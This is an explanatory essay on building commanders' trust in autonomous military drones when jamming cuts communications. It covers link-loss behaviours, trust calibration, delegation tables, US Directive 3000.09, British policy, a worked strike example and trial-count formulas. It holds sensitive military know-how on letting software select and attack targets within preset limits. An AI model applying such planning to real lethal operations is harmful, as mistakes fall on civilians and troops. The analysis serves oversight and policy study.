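# Building commanders' trust in autonomous military systems: training under jamming and the limits of test ranges

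## What a commander has to trust when communications fail

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once started, selects and carries out some actions without further human input. Such systems include aircraft, boats, ground vehicles and submersibles, and most still exchange data with people for much of a mission. Electronic attack, the use of electromagnetic energy against an opponent's equipment, can stop that exchange by jamming, which obscures a radio signal with noise, or by spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. An operation is comms-denied when a system cannot exchange any data with its operators, and degraded when the exchange is partial or intermittent.

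Suppose an infantry company sends a drone over a ridge to find and strike an artillery battery. Six minutes into the flight, the picture on the operator's screen freezes. In half an hour the company has to cross open ground that the battery can reach. Crossing may be reasonable if the drone is still on its way, but disastrous if it has turned round, landed in a field or followed a false position signal somewhere else. The commander cannot find out which has happened, so he or she has to act on an assumption about what the drone is doing, and the grounds for that assumption have to exist before the drone takes off.

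David Breede, deputy director for acquisition at US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa in May 2026 that over 20 years American forces had come to depend on "full connection with higher headquarters". *Contested RF world demands new approach to UAS trust, USSOCOM official says* (Taylor, 2026) reports that he considered the difficulty psychological and institutional as well as technical. He said that people who send out a fully autonomous system have to trust it to carry out its mission unseen, then return and report how the mission went. Expecting a return and a report is optimistic for many drones, because a one-way attack drone does not come back and cannot send a report if the jamming holds.

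Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. The advice appears in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Leidos, Primer AI and other companies with defence business supported the report and have a stake in its conclusions. But Breede, who speaks for a buyer, starts from much the same assumption.

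### Four connections that fail separately

"Losing contact" can mean losing any of several connections. The control link carries commands from the operator to the drone, and a return link carries video and data back. The drone also works out its position from satellite signals, such as GPS, which depend on neither link. The operator's unit is connected to higher headquarters, which supplies permissions, fresh intelligence and warnings about friendly troops. A forward team can lose its connection to headquarters and still have full control of its drone.

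These connections can fail one at a time because jamming acts on receivers. A jammer close to the drone can cut the control link while video still reaches the operator. A jammer close to the operator can block the video while commands still reach the drone. Satellite signals are very faint at ground level, so a modest transmitter can jam them while radio links on other frequencies keep working.

Even hobbyists' software allows for lost contact. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source drone autopilot, describes separate automatic responses to separate failures, each chosen by the user in advance. The response to lost contact is called the drone's link-loss behaviour. Another edition of the manual, PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, lists the options when a drone loses its ground-station link in mid-mission. It can hold position, return, land, terminate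 the flight or do nothing special, after a delay that the user also sets. If several failures coincide, the autopilot takes the more severe response, so a drone set to return after one failure may land because of another. That difference matters a good deal over enemy ground. A drone also needs some idea of where it is to fly home, and an opponent who jams the control link has good reason to jam satellite navigation as well.

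The effect of each loss depends on how much of the flight the drone handles itself. The table shows the usual pattern for a remotely piloted drone, for one with automatic terminal guidance (the operator picks a target, then the drone locks on and steers the last stretch itself), and for one that runs a whole mission alone.

| What fails | Remotely piloted | Automatic terminal guidance | Whole mission alone |
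|---|---|---|---|
| Control link | The pilot can no longer steer; the drone follows its link-loss setting or crashes | Before lock-on, as for a piloted drone; after lock-on the attack goes ahead and nobody can call it off | The mission goes on; nobody can redirect or recall the drone |
| Video and data return | The pilot flies blind and may well lose the drone | Before lock-on the operator cannot pick a target; afterwards nobody sees the result | The mission goes on; the commander learns the result late or never |
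| Satellite navigation | The pilot can steer by the picture, but an automatic return may fail | The approach gets harder; a final run steered by camera changes little | The drone gets lost unless it can fix its position another way; a spoofed signal may lead it astray without warning |
| Contact with higher headquarters | The drone flies as before; its crew gets no new permissions or warnings | As for a piloted drone | The drone flies as before, on orders that may have gone stale |

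A drone that loses its operator's link can at least hold, land or go home if it has a working autopilot and a usable position. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, takes a bleaker view of the first column. It says most uncrewed systems become "scrap" without the link, falling or drifting off course. That is too strong for a drone with both, but closer to the truth when satellite navigation is also lost.

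Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces use in combat, shortens the period in which jamming can defeat an attack. It covers the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. The flight before that still needs a pilot or another means of navigation. On the last column, CSIS holds that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy, and names Russia's V2U drone as the closest example.

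Makers' descriptions can blur these distinctions. Tycho.AI, a Massachusetts company, presents its Halley drone as able to fly fully autonomously without satellite navigation, by tracking its own movement with a camera and matching what it sees against satellite images. But in *U.S. military tests Tycho.AI cannibal drone for contested scenarios* (Camargos Pereira, 2026), a company executive says that when Halley attacks, software classifies the object and a human then confirms it. That confirmation requires a communications link. Even if the company's description is accurate, a commander would be wrong to conclude from it that Halley can attack without human involvement.

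### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on why people do or do not depend on machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The company commander is in that situation because the drone may not deal with the battery, and soldiers may die if it does not. The commander would not need trust if the outcome were certain or nothing were at stake.

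A machine's trustworthiness is how well it performs under stated conditions, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is whether a person actually hands the task to the machine. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust an automatic mode but have no time to engage it. A commander may trust a drone's target recognition but keep the decision to fire because the operation's rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) reserve it for a person. Conversely, a unit may send a drone it has little faith in because it has no other way to see over a ridge.

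Calibrated trust matches the system's trustworthiness under the conditions in question. Suppose a drone completes 19 flights out of 20 in clear air and 12 out of 20 under jamming. A commander who expects 19 in both cases has calibrated trust in clear air but overtrust under jamming, meaning trust beyond what performance warrants. One who expects 12 in both has undertrust in clear air, which Lee and See call distrust. They add two refinements. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and a commander who calls both results "fairly reliable" has little of it. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment. A drone may navigate well but recognise vehicles badly, and jamming may disrupt its navigation for five minutes and then stop, so "Do you trust this drone?" is too general a question to put to a commander.

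For overtrust, Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For undertrust, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Temperament alone does not explain either error, and people inclined to trust automation can still monitor it attentively. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7 per cent.

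In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had named the matching behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect of automation, which they trace commonly to false alarms, a problem designers invite when they forget how rare the target is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vehicles, ten are missile launchers. A detector flags nine of the ten, and also 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50, so only nine of its 59 alarms are right. The detector is respectable by most standards, but an operator who has chased five or six false alarms for every real one will probably stop checking its alarms.

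Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without considering the people around it, who are left to do whatever the machine doesn't. A commander can do the same by delegating everything the drone can do and leaving its operator to intervene when it fails.

### The operator's trust and the commander's

The person who flies a drone every week learns how it behaves. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). An operator learns about the first two by handling the system, finding, for example, that it wobbles in a crosswind, mistakes tractors for lorries, or takes twenty seconds to detect a lost link. At the same Tampa conference, Captain James Clark, who commands a Naval Special Warfare task force, argued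 for building this kind of trust. *Obstacles remain regarding broader use of UUVs by U.S. military* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports him as saying that fighting societies had spent thousands of years developing trust among warriors and now had to build it between the operator and the machine.

The commander who authorises a mission may never have operated the drone. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), writing largely from the US Army's research laboratory, describe how heavily commanders depend on their staff to process and analyse information and recommend a course of action. Commanders learn about a drone mostly from test reports, the maker's specifications, colleagues' stories and the operator's opinion. Lee and See treat such indirect trust as normal. People trust engineers they have never met because they trust the education and regulation behind the title. The strength of this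 trust depends partly on whether a person can connect other people's experiences with the situation at hand. That connection is hard to make for drones under jamming, because a commander can infer little from a hundred good flights without jamming unless somebody can explain what jamming changes.

Secondhand trust has another weakness when communications fail. People normally adjust their trust in a machine by using it and seeing what happens, but when a drone vanishes under jamming, its operator has to guess whether it missed, crashed or succeeded out of sight. The drones that return bring their records with them, so a unit that learns only from those records will learn more about successes than about failures. The operator gradually becomes overconfident, and so does the commander, who relies on the operator's judgement without having seen any of the flights.

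### Mission command, with a machine as the subordinate

Commanders lost sight of their subordinates long before there were drones. Madison and colleagues recall the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, where communication problems and confusion left British forces struggling to judge how their attack was going. Armies' established answer is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and the result wanted and leaves the method to subordinates. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, quote the US Army's 2019 doctrine, which describes it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralizes execution appropriate to the situation". *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago and notes that NATO has adopted it as its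 command philosophy.

An order in this style might be to keep the enemy from crossing the river before dawn. A lieutenant who finds the bridge already down will look for a ford. Hepworth and colleagues treat an autonomous drone somewhat like this lieutenant, as a subordinate who knows the intent but is out of radio contact. They argue that constant supervision is impossible once the link breaks, and that a commander should instead delegate authority to the machine within a stated intent.

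Hepworth and colleagues' own account shows the limits of comparing a machine to a lieutenant. A commander and a lieutenant trust each other, and that trust rests on shared experience. A commander can have confidence in a machine's behaviour, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues reproduce ratings from a 2020 paper of how well the principles of mission command carry over to machines. Competence and risk acceptance carry over, mutual trust does not, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative are rated "yes and no". Progress in AI since then may have changed some of the "yes and no" ratings. The rating for risk acceptance seems generous in any case, because although software can estimate a risk and act on a threshold, it has nothing to lose, and a person still has to set the threshold and answer for it.

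Armies also check a human subordinate's understanding before contact is lost. Madison and colleagues explain that in a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words, and in a back briefing they set out in detail how they plan to carry it out, including the risks. These briefings reveal misunderstandings while there is still time to correct them. The PX4 autopilot allows a limited version of this check. In a PX4 simulation, a user can trigger combinations of failures and see how the autopilot responds, which works because fixed rules govern the response. No comparable set of rules lists everything a learned target-recognition program might do with a half-hidden lorry in bad light, so for such functions the commander needs a record of what the program did in trials.

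### Testing a system and training people

Testing finds out how trustworthy a system is and gives its makers a chance to improve it. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes an effort with this aim, as most commercial firms lack access to places where they could refine their drones under realistic field conditions. Training, by contrast, changes people. In the Army staff exercises that Madison and colleagues describe, a staff practises sharing information, making recommendations and issuing orders under simulated conditions, without the whole unit having to deploy. Daniels draws a similar distinction, calling the acquisition of military AI one challenge and building servicemembers' trust in it another.

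One field event can serve both testing and training, but the two purposes conflict. A tester wants to repeat the same jamming against the same drone until the failures form a pattern. A trainer wants the jamming to surprise the staff, and may need it only once if they handle it badly and learn from it. Success at one does not bring success at the other. Engineers can make a drone perform much better under jamming, but commanders who have not heard about the improvement may still not use it. An exercise can also raise a staff's trust in a drone that has not improved. If the simulated drone always returns when the link fails, the staff will learn to expect the same from the real one.

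## Deciding what to delegate before the link is lost

The company commander whose drone vanished behind the ridge had to guess what it was doing. A delegation table reduces that guesswork. It lists a mission's decisions and shows who or what makes each one when the link is full, degraded or lost. Commanders will revise the table after training, but they need a first version to train with. The table is easier to write by starting from the mission than from the drone's settings menu. Someone or something has to choose the route, the search area and the landing place, identify targets, approve attacks and decide when to give up.

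The table below does this for the company's mission, assuming a reusable drone that carries four small munitions and can still exchange text messages and occasional still pictures when the link is too poor for video.

| Decision | Full link | Degraded link | Lost link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Operator steers | Software flies the planned route; operator can change it by message | Software flies the planned route, with detours inside a set corridor |
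| Search area | Commander can move it at any time | Commander can switch to a second area agreed before launch | Nobody can change it |
| Identification | Operator, helped by software | Software proposes; operator confirms from a still picture | Software, for one type of vehicle only |
| Engagement | Commander approves each attack | Commander approves each attack by message; no reply means no attack | Software, within limits set before launch |
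| Abort | Commander or operator | Commander or operator; software if it reaches a limit | Software, when it reaches a limit |
| Recovery | Operator picks the landing place | Operator picks one of two sites | Software uses the first site, or the second if the first is out of reach |

A person can make any decision withheld from the software while the link is full or degraded, but not once it is lost. For each cell in the last column, either the software makes the decision or the action is not taken. A plan that leaves "ask the operator" in that column hides this choice, because no operator can answer.

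The same difficulty affects schemes that adjust a machine's authority as events unfold. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a planning cell in which a person and an AI system weigh a strike's military advantage against the expected harm to civilians. The AI's authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

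The starting values are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, which give 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875, or 0.18, so authority grows. Maathuis and Cools intend uncertainty as a brake. But if it runs from 0 to 1, as the other quantities seem to, even maximum uncertainty would leave a rate of about +0.02, and authority would start to shrink only after trust or awareness had fallen. Something like that happened in their simulation. Authority rose gradually for half an hour, then trust collapsed and authority fell with it, faster than the oversight process could lower it in a controlled way. They chose the numbers for illustration, so the result is no guide to real units. A brake of this kind could still be useful on a drone under jamming, provided somebody has settled what happens when it comes on, since there is no person behind the ridge to take over as there is in a planning cell.

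The degraded column must define what silence means. If the drone requests permission to attack and receives no reply, the commander may have refused or a message may have been lost, so "no attack" is the safer interpretation. The operator and the drone may also be following different columns. When a jammer near the operator blocks the video but not the commands, the operator sees a failing link while the drone's receiver registers a healthy signal. One remedy is for the operator's station to acknowledge the video as it arrives, and for the drone to treat the link as degraded when the acknowledgements stop. Contact may also return for ten seconds and then drop again. A sensible rule would let a person cancel an attack during any contact, however brief, but would return other decisions to people only after the link had held for a while.

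### Limits in place of supervision

An operator with a live picture corrects a drone in flight, often without thinking. Before a flight without contact, the commander has to turn those corrections into limits that software can check.

In a collection of articles from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, Jules Hurst offers a test for when an algorithm that identifies objects may run unsupervised. The likely harm from a mistake should be small compared with the benefit, or reversible, or an operator should be able to reduce the risk through control measures. A drone that photographs the wrong lorry passes easily. Bombing the lorry is irreversible and probably does too much harm to justify the benefit, so the case for letting software attack alone depends almost entirely on the control measures and on enough trials under jamming to show that they work.

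An area limit keeps the drone away from places where the commander would have refused an attack, such as a farm whose family has stayed. If the drone's estimate of its position is 300 metres out, the boundary is too. The commander can allow for ordinary drift by setting permission to attack to lapse once the likely error passes a threshold. A drone that drifts by 10 metres a minute between camera fixes would reach a 100-metre threshold after cloud had blocked its camera for ten minutes. Spoofing is harder to allow for, because a spoofed drone may calculate a small error and still be over the wrong valley. Permission should also lapse if the satellite position doesn't match the camera fix.

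A time limit should depend on whichever part of the commander's information will go out of date first. A bridge will stay in place, but a self-propelled gun may drive off soon after firing, and friendly troops may arrive at a time the commander knows to the minute.

Target type matters because, as Hurst explains, machine-learning software identifies objects reliably only when conditions match those in its training. He cites a Google algorithm that easily recognised vehicles driving on the road but made startling errors when they were overturned. A commander does better to pick a target that few other objects resemble and that civilians do not own, such as a tracked gun with a long barrel rather than a pickup truck.

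A commander can limit repeated mistakes by capping the number of attacks. Hurst points out that a human driver who hits a pedestrian stops at once, while a self-driving car might carry on, because an algorithm lacks the context to detect its own error. If poor light leads the software to classify a combine harvester as a gun, it will probably do the same with the next harvester. A commander who expects three guns can allow three attacks, since a fourth "gun" would be a sign that something was wrong.

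Abort conditions have to be things the drone can measure, such as fuel, damage, likely position error or an unlisted vehicle close to the target. An autopilot can't act on an instruction like "abort if the situation changes", even though a lieutenant would understand it.

### Return, wait, continue or abort

A drone's link-loss behaviour governs the rest of its flight. Returning saves the drone if all goes well, and when it reappears the commander at least knows that the mission was not carried out. But the drone needs working navigation to return, and an enemy who watches it fly straight home learns where it took off and can shell the site. An indirect route and a landing site well away from the operator reduce that risk but use more fuel. Whatever the route, a fleet set to return gives the enemy an easy defence, because switching on a jammer sends every drone away.

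Waiting suits short interruptions. A drone that circles where it lost contact may regain the link within a minute if a hill or a passing jammer caused the break. If the jammer stays in place, the drone keeps circling within its range, burning fuel and exposed to gunfire. The drone also needs to know its position to hold it, and without satellite navigation or a camera fix, it drifts downwind.

Only a drone that continues its mission after losing the link can still complete it. Matthew Corbett describes how this might work in a fictional example in the same Modern War Institute collection. Jamming cuts off a unit's reconnaissance drones, which revert to key tasks programmed before launch. They fly to each likely target area in turn and scan video frames for items on a list of priority targets. Without GPS, they navigate by motion sensors and by mapping their surroundings. A drone that finds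 a target estimates its grid reference and flies back to where it lost the link, then on towards its operator until contact returns. It then sends the location for artillery to use. Corbett notes that the techniques exist but that no single military system combined them when he wrote. As with any return flight, the enemy can follow the drone's path to the operator.

A drone that continues its mission after losing the link may act on stale information. The guns may have moved, a ceasefire may have begun, or friendly troops may have reached the position. Corbett's drone only reports, so a person has a chance to notice that the sighting is old, which they would not have if the drone itself attacked.

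Aborting, which may mean landing at once or cutting the motor, ends the uncertainty about what the drone will do next. But the drone may fall on someone, or the enemy may capture it intact, with any data it holds. Aborting also makes little sense when the link is lost for only ten seconds.

A commander can chain these behaviours, for example by having the drone wait for one minute, continue until a set time, then return by a dog-leg. The chain should be simple enough for somebody with a map and a watch to work out roughly where the drone is, because that estimate is the only supervision left once the link is lost.

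### Delegating to people and to machines

Jamming heavy enough to cut a company off from its drone may also cut it off from battalion headquarters. Headquarters then has to leave some of its usual decisions to the company commander, who has to leave some of the drone operator's usual decisions to software.

A captain can lose her link to the drone or her link to battalion, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose battalion must normally approve any strike within a kilometre of a village. If only the drone's link fails, battalion can still refuse, but the refusal will not reach the drone. If only the link to battalion fails, the captain can see the village on the screen but has no authority to approve a strike near it. Headquarters has to delegate that authority to her before she can delegate it to the drone. Even then, headquarters may have given it to her because it trusts her judgement,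 and when the drone attacks alone she will only have judged in advance what sort of target it might meet. The order should therefore state whether she may pass the authority on to a machine.

Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, determining roles and responsibilities, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can complete the first three before launch, but jamming prevents monitoring. A lieutenant out of contact can partly make up for this by checking his own progress against the intent, while a drone can do so only as far as its abort conditions allow.

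Practising without contact exposes what a plan has left undecided. While radios work, a staff can put off deciding exceptions, because subordinates can follow an instruction such as "call me if you find civilians". When an exercise removes the radios, they can't call, and nobody has decided what to do if the guns are beside a farm, or whether the captain or the drone may fire if battalion is silent. Leaders who have run into a few of these gaps have good reason to settle intent, authority and exceptions in advance.

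### Directive 3000.09

In the United States, the table must also comply with the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its latest update to January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, called the directive "relatively obscure" and placed it at the centre of Washington's argument over military AI. The update was still pending in July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since, so the 2023 text still appears to be current.

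The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official went further in June 2026, stating that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Bloomberg report on NDTV that quotes the official, also describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April. The doctrine envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says US forces may have to adopt completely autonomous ones. Because monitoring needs a link, a monitored system is completely autonomous while it is heavily jammed.

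An autonomous weapon, in the directive's sense, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode meant to work autonomously. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking materiel rather than people, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely conflate such categories, which can lead to dangerous oversights.

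The entry in the company's table for engagement with a lost link therefore determines the approval route. If the entry is "nobody", the drone may count as semi-autonomous and go through ordinary procurement. If it is "software", senior officials must have approved that mode twice, and a captain cannot create it in the field. Unarmed drones fall outside the directive, even if artillery acts on their reports. Jamming also complicates the exemption for operator-supervised weapons, which covers networked defences where the weapon is not at the base it protects. Supervision of these weapons may depend on a link that an attacker can cut.

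The directive's policy section has no separate rule for lost communications. The closest requirement is that testing, training and doctrine provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator, so when the link is down it must terminate. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original approval, so a drone altered to cope with a new kind of jamming may need one. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version had already listed jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. It used the term "unintended engagement" for a failure that harms people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

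Another provision requires the interface to show clearly which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. This comes close to requiring a delegation table.

The update has to deal with an awkward definition in the White House memorandum, which requires AI for national security to be controllable and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Under a strict reading, no drone is controllable while its link is down. Onboard abort conditions might count as corrective action, but nobody is monitoring the outcomes during that time.

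### The British policy

British policy is worded just as loosely. *Βρετανία* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος relaying the Financial Times, describes a 2022 policy under which people must be involved in identifying, selecting and attacking targets to a degree that suits the context. In May 2026 Al Carns, speaking as armed forces minister, argued that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because adversaries will not observe the same constraints. He maintained that this was consistent with existing policy, and given the wording he may have been right. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering whether to lift a requirement that humans always choose targets, which seems stricter than the 2022 wording.

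Neither government has fixed how much human involvement is enough. The American directive ties its phrase to named approvals and to limits of time and area that a tester can check. The British phrase by itself gives a commander less to write in a table, although British forces may have more detailed, unpublished orders. A new British government has since taken office. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October that it had become more committed to its ambitions for AI.

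### Whether advance authorisation is control

Both policies leave room for the claim that a person who sets limits beforehand has exercised real control. Hepworth and colleagues call their version, delegation within a commander's intent, "meaningful human command". In the literature they review, definitions of the older term, "meaningful human control", commonly have four requirements: trained and well-informed operators, a means of intervening and time to use it, a predictable and well-tested system, and an accountability framework that covers the system's whole life. A lost link removes the means of intervening, which is one reason Hepworth and colleagues consider the standard too limiting for war. They reject the idea that nobody is responsible for an autonomous weapon, because a chain of human decisions always leads to its deployment.

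The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, whose version relies on "advanced control directives", bounded instructions for what a system may do in a range of scenarios. They are modelled on advance care directives, in which patients set out the treatment they would accept if they could no longer speak for themselves. The comparison is apt but slightly uncomfortable, because such a document can easily omit the situation that actually arises.

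Deciding early has much to recommend it. A commander at a planning table may have maps, a legal adviser and an hour, while an operator whose video feed is breaking up may have four seconds. People on the spot also make terrible mistakes. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) makes the case for human judgment, and opens with Ramos's Ranger platoon twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Its title is a reminder that having a human present does not guarantee the right decision.

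The objection is that the situation may change after contact ends. If a person approves an attack on a gun at five o'clock, a bus may have stopped beside it by half past. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht, believes that removing people from targeting decisions could put considerable pressure on existing legal frameworks, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. As an example of the danger, the newspaper cites an incident in May when two Ukrainian drones hit an oil installation in Latvia by mistake. An area limit should prevent such accidents, but only while the drone's navigation works.

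Armies already fire weapons they cannot recall, such as artillery shells, and defenders of advance authorisation can cite this as precedent. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place somebody chose, whereas a drone without a link may spend half an hour selecting a target from whatever it finds. Much of the disagreement is about how long ago a person last judged the scene and how much of the choice of target that person left open. Advance authorisation gives real control over a ten-minute search for tracked guns in an empty valley, but it is close to a formality for an hour-long search above a village.

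In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people treat autonomous and opaque systems, at least at first, rather like dogs, and regard themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler who lets a dog off the lead is responsible for what it does, even if its mind is hard to read. Wood also objects to rating trust on a single scale. A system that strikes less reliably because it has a safeguard for civilians may be more ethical, and a drone that suits a unit in open war may be wrong for peacekeepers. On this view, a drone that brings its munitions home because an unlisted vehicle stood near the target has worked properly, even if it counts as a failure in the strike record.

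The dog-handler analogy helps least once the link is lost. A handler normally keeps the dog within sight or call, and the dog stays the same from week to week, while a software update can change a drone overnight. Wood accepts that the comparison has limits. He also argues that trust in lethal settings cannot be reduced to lists of "dos and don'ts", which is a fair warning about delegation tables. An operator's feel for a particular drone is useful, but only that operator has it, and battalion and the neighbouring unit need something they can read.

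Judging whether advance authorisation works also requires records of what happened afterwards. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises British plans over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. If he is right about the records, the ministry would struggle to learn which of its authorisations had gone wrong.

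### Forty minutes without contact

In a worked example of the company's mission, headquarters expects three self-propelled guns behind the ridge. The drone takes off at 05:00, flies at a kilometre a minute and can stay up for 75 minutes. Its autonomous mode has the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires. The commander authorises up to three attacks, on self-propelled guns only, until 05:26. The drone may attack only inside a box three kilometres by two that begins eight kilometres from the launch point. It may not attack if an unlisted vehicle is within 100 metres of the target or if the likely position error exceeds 100 metres. An inhabited farm stands 500 metres outside the box. Battalion has agreed to this plan and told other units to stay out of the box until 05:26.

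After that time the drone flies to a waiting point, well to one side of its outbound route. If contact has not returned by 06:00, it flies on to a landing site away from the company. The company is due to cross the open ground at 05:36.

| Time | What the drone does | What the commander knows |
|---|---|---|
| 05:06 | Loses its link six kilometres out and flies on | The picture has frozen |
| 05:07 | Switches to its lost-link rules after a minute without contact | The last column of the table applies |
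| 05:08 | Enters the box and starts to search | By the clock, it should be in the box |
| 05:14 | Attacks and destroys a gun | Nothing new |
| 05:19 | Records a second gun between the box and the farm, and does not attack | Nothing new |
| 05:21 | Goes on searching, with two attacks left | Battalion reports that the crew of a gun inside the box has offered by radio to surrender |
| 05:26 | Loses permission to attack and leaves for the waiting point | It can no longer attack |
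| 05:36 | Circles at the waiting point | The crossing is due, and at least two guns may still be in action |
| 05:46 | Regains its link and sends its report | One gun destroyed, one located near the farm, one not found |

At 05:21 the permission to attack the third gun becomes wrong and nobody can withdraw it, which is the danger raised in the objection to advance authorisation. The deadline limits that danger to five minutes, instead of the 25 it would have lasted if the permission had run until contact returned. Because battalion knows the limits on the permission, it can also tell the crew to get well away from the gun until 05:26. It could not give that advice with any confidence if the drone might be attacking, waiting or on its way home.

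By 05:36 the commander can be fairly sure that the drone is no longer attacking, but does not know whether it hit anything. The gun near the farm can in fact still fire on the crossing. A prudent commander would assume that every attack failed, so the company needs smoke, supporting artillery or a later start.

If the commander had chosen "return", the drone would have turned round at 05:07, seven kilometres out, and landed at about 05:14. It would have attacked nothing, but the commander would have had 22 minutes to find another way of dealing with the guns. "Wait" would have kept it circling, with all its munitions, until ten minutes after the crossing was due. "Continue" without the box might well have destroyed the gun near the farm, and perhaps part of the farm too. A commander who has only the drone has a much stronger reason to let it continue than one with artillery on call, who loses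 little by choosing "return".

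## Setting how many jammed trials a delegation needs

In the worked example, the commander let a drone search and attack by itself for 18 minutes. The claim that the drone "works under jamming" is too vague to justify that decision, because no trial could contradict it. A testable claim has to define the task, what counts as a failure, the jamming the drone will face and the highest acceptable failure rate.

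For the company's drone, a testable claim might be that it makes a wrong attack on fewer than 5 flights in 100 when it flies in daylight over farmland and low hills, with its control link and satellite navigation jammed from six kilometres out. An attack is wrong if the target is not a self-propelled gun, or if the attack is outside the box, after the deadline or within 100 metres of an unlisted vehicle.

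Even with that wording, a careless trial can make the drone look better than it is. Testers have to put combine harvesters in the box, in realistic numbers, to find out whether the drone attacks them by mistake. If the software mistakes one harmless vehicle in 100 for a gun, a flight that passes ten harmless vehicles has nearly a 10 per cent chance of a wrong attack. Testers also need the log from the drone's receiver to confirm that it was jammed, since a hill can block the jammer's signal. Before the first flight, they should agree how to count a drone that vanishes. Counting it as a failure is the cautious choice.

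A good score for one component cannot replace this count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. A recognition program might label 98 per cent of test photographs correctly and still do badly on a mission where guns appear at angles missing from the photographs.

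### How much failure is tolerable

How often the drone may fail depends partly on the commander's fallback, such as artillery on call. A short formula gives the tolerable rate. Let B be the benefit of success, H the harm of a wrong action, F the value of the fallback and p the failure rate, with B, H and F in the same units. Delegating is better than the fallback when

(1 − p) × B − p × H > F

which rearranges to

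p < (B − F) / (B + H)

Suppose the commander values destroying the guns before the crossing at 100 and sets the harm of a wrong attack at 900. If the fallback is worth 50, the tolerable failure rate is 50 / 1,000, or 5 per cent. The table shows the tolerable rate for different fallback values and, using a rule derived below, the number of failure-free runs needed to show that the drone meets each rate.

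| Fallback | Value | Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 10% | 29 |
| Later crossing behind smoke | 50 | 5% | 59 |
| Artillery on call | 90 | 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes that every flight ends in either success or a wrong attack. But a drone may find nothing, or bring its munitions home because a van stood beside the gun. If those flights are worth nothing to the commander, they reduce the margin for wrong attacks. With success on 70 flights in 100 and a fallback worth 50 successes, the drone can make wrong attacks on only about 2.2 per cent of flights, which takes 134 runs without a wrong attack to show. If it succeeds on half its flights or fewer, it is no better than the fallback even if it never makes a wrong attack. The trial therefore has to measure successes as well as wrong attacks.

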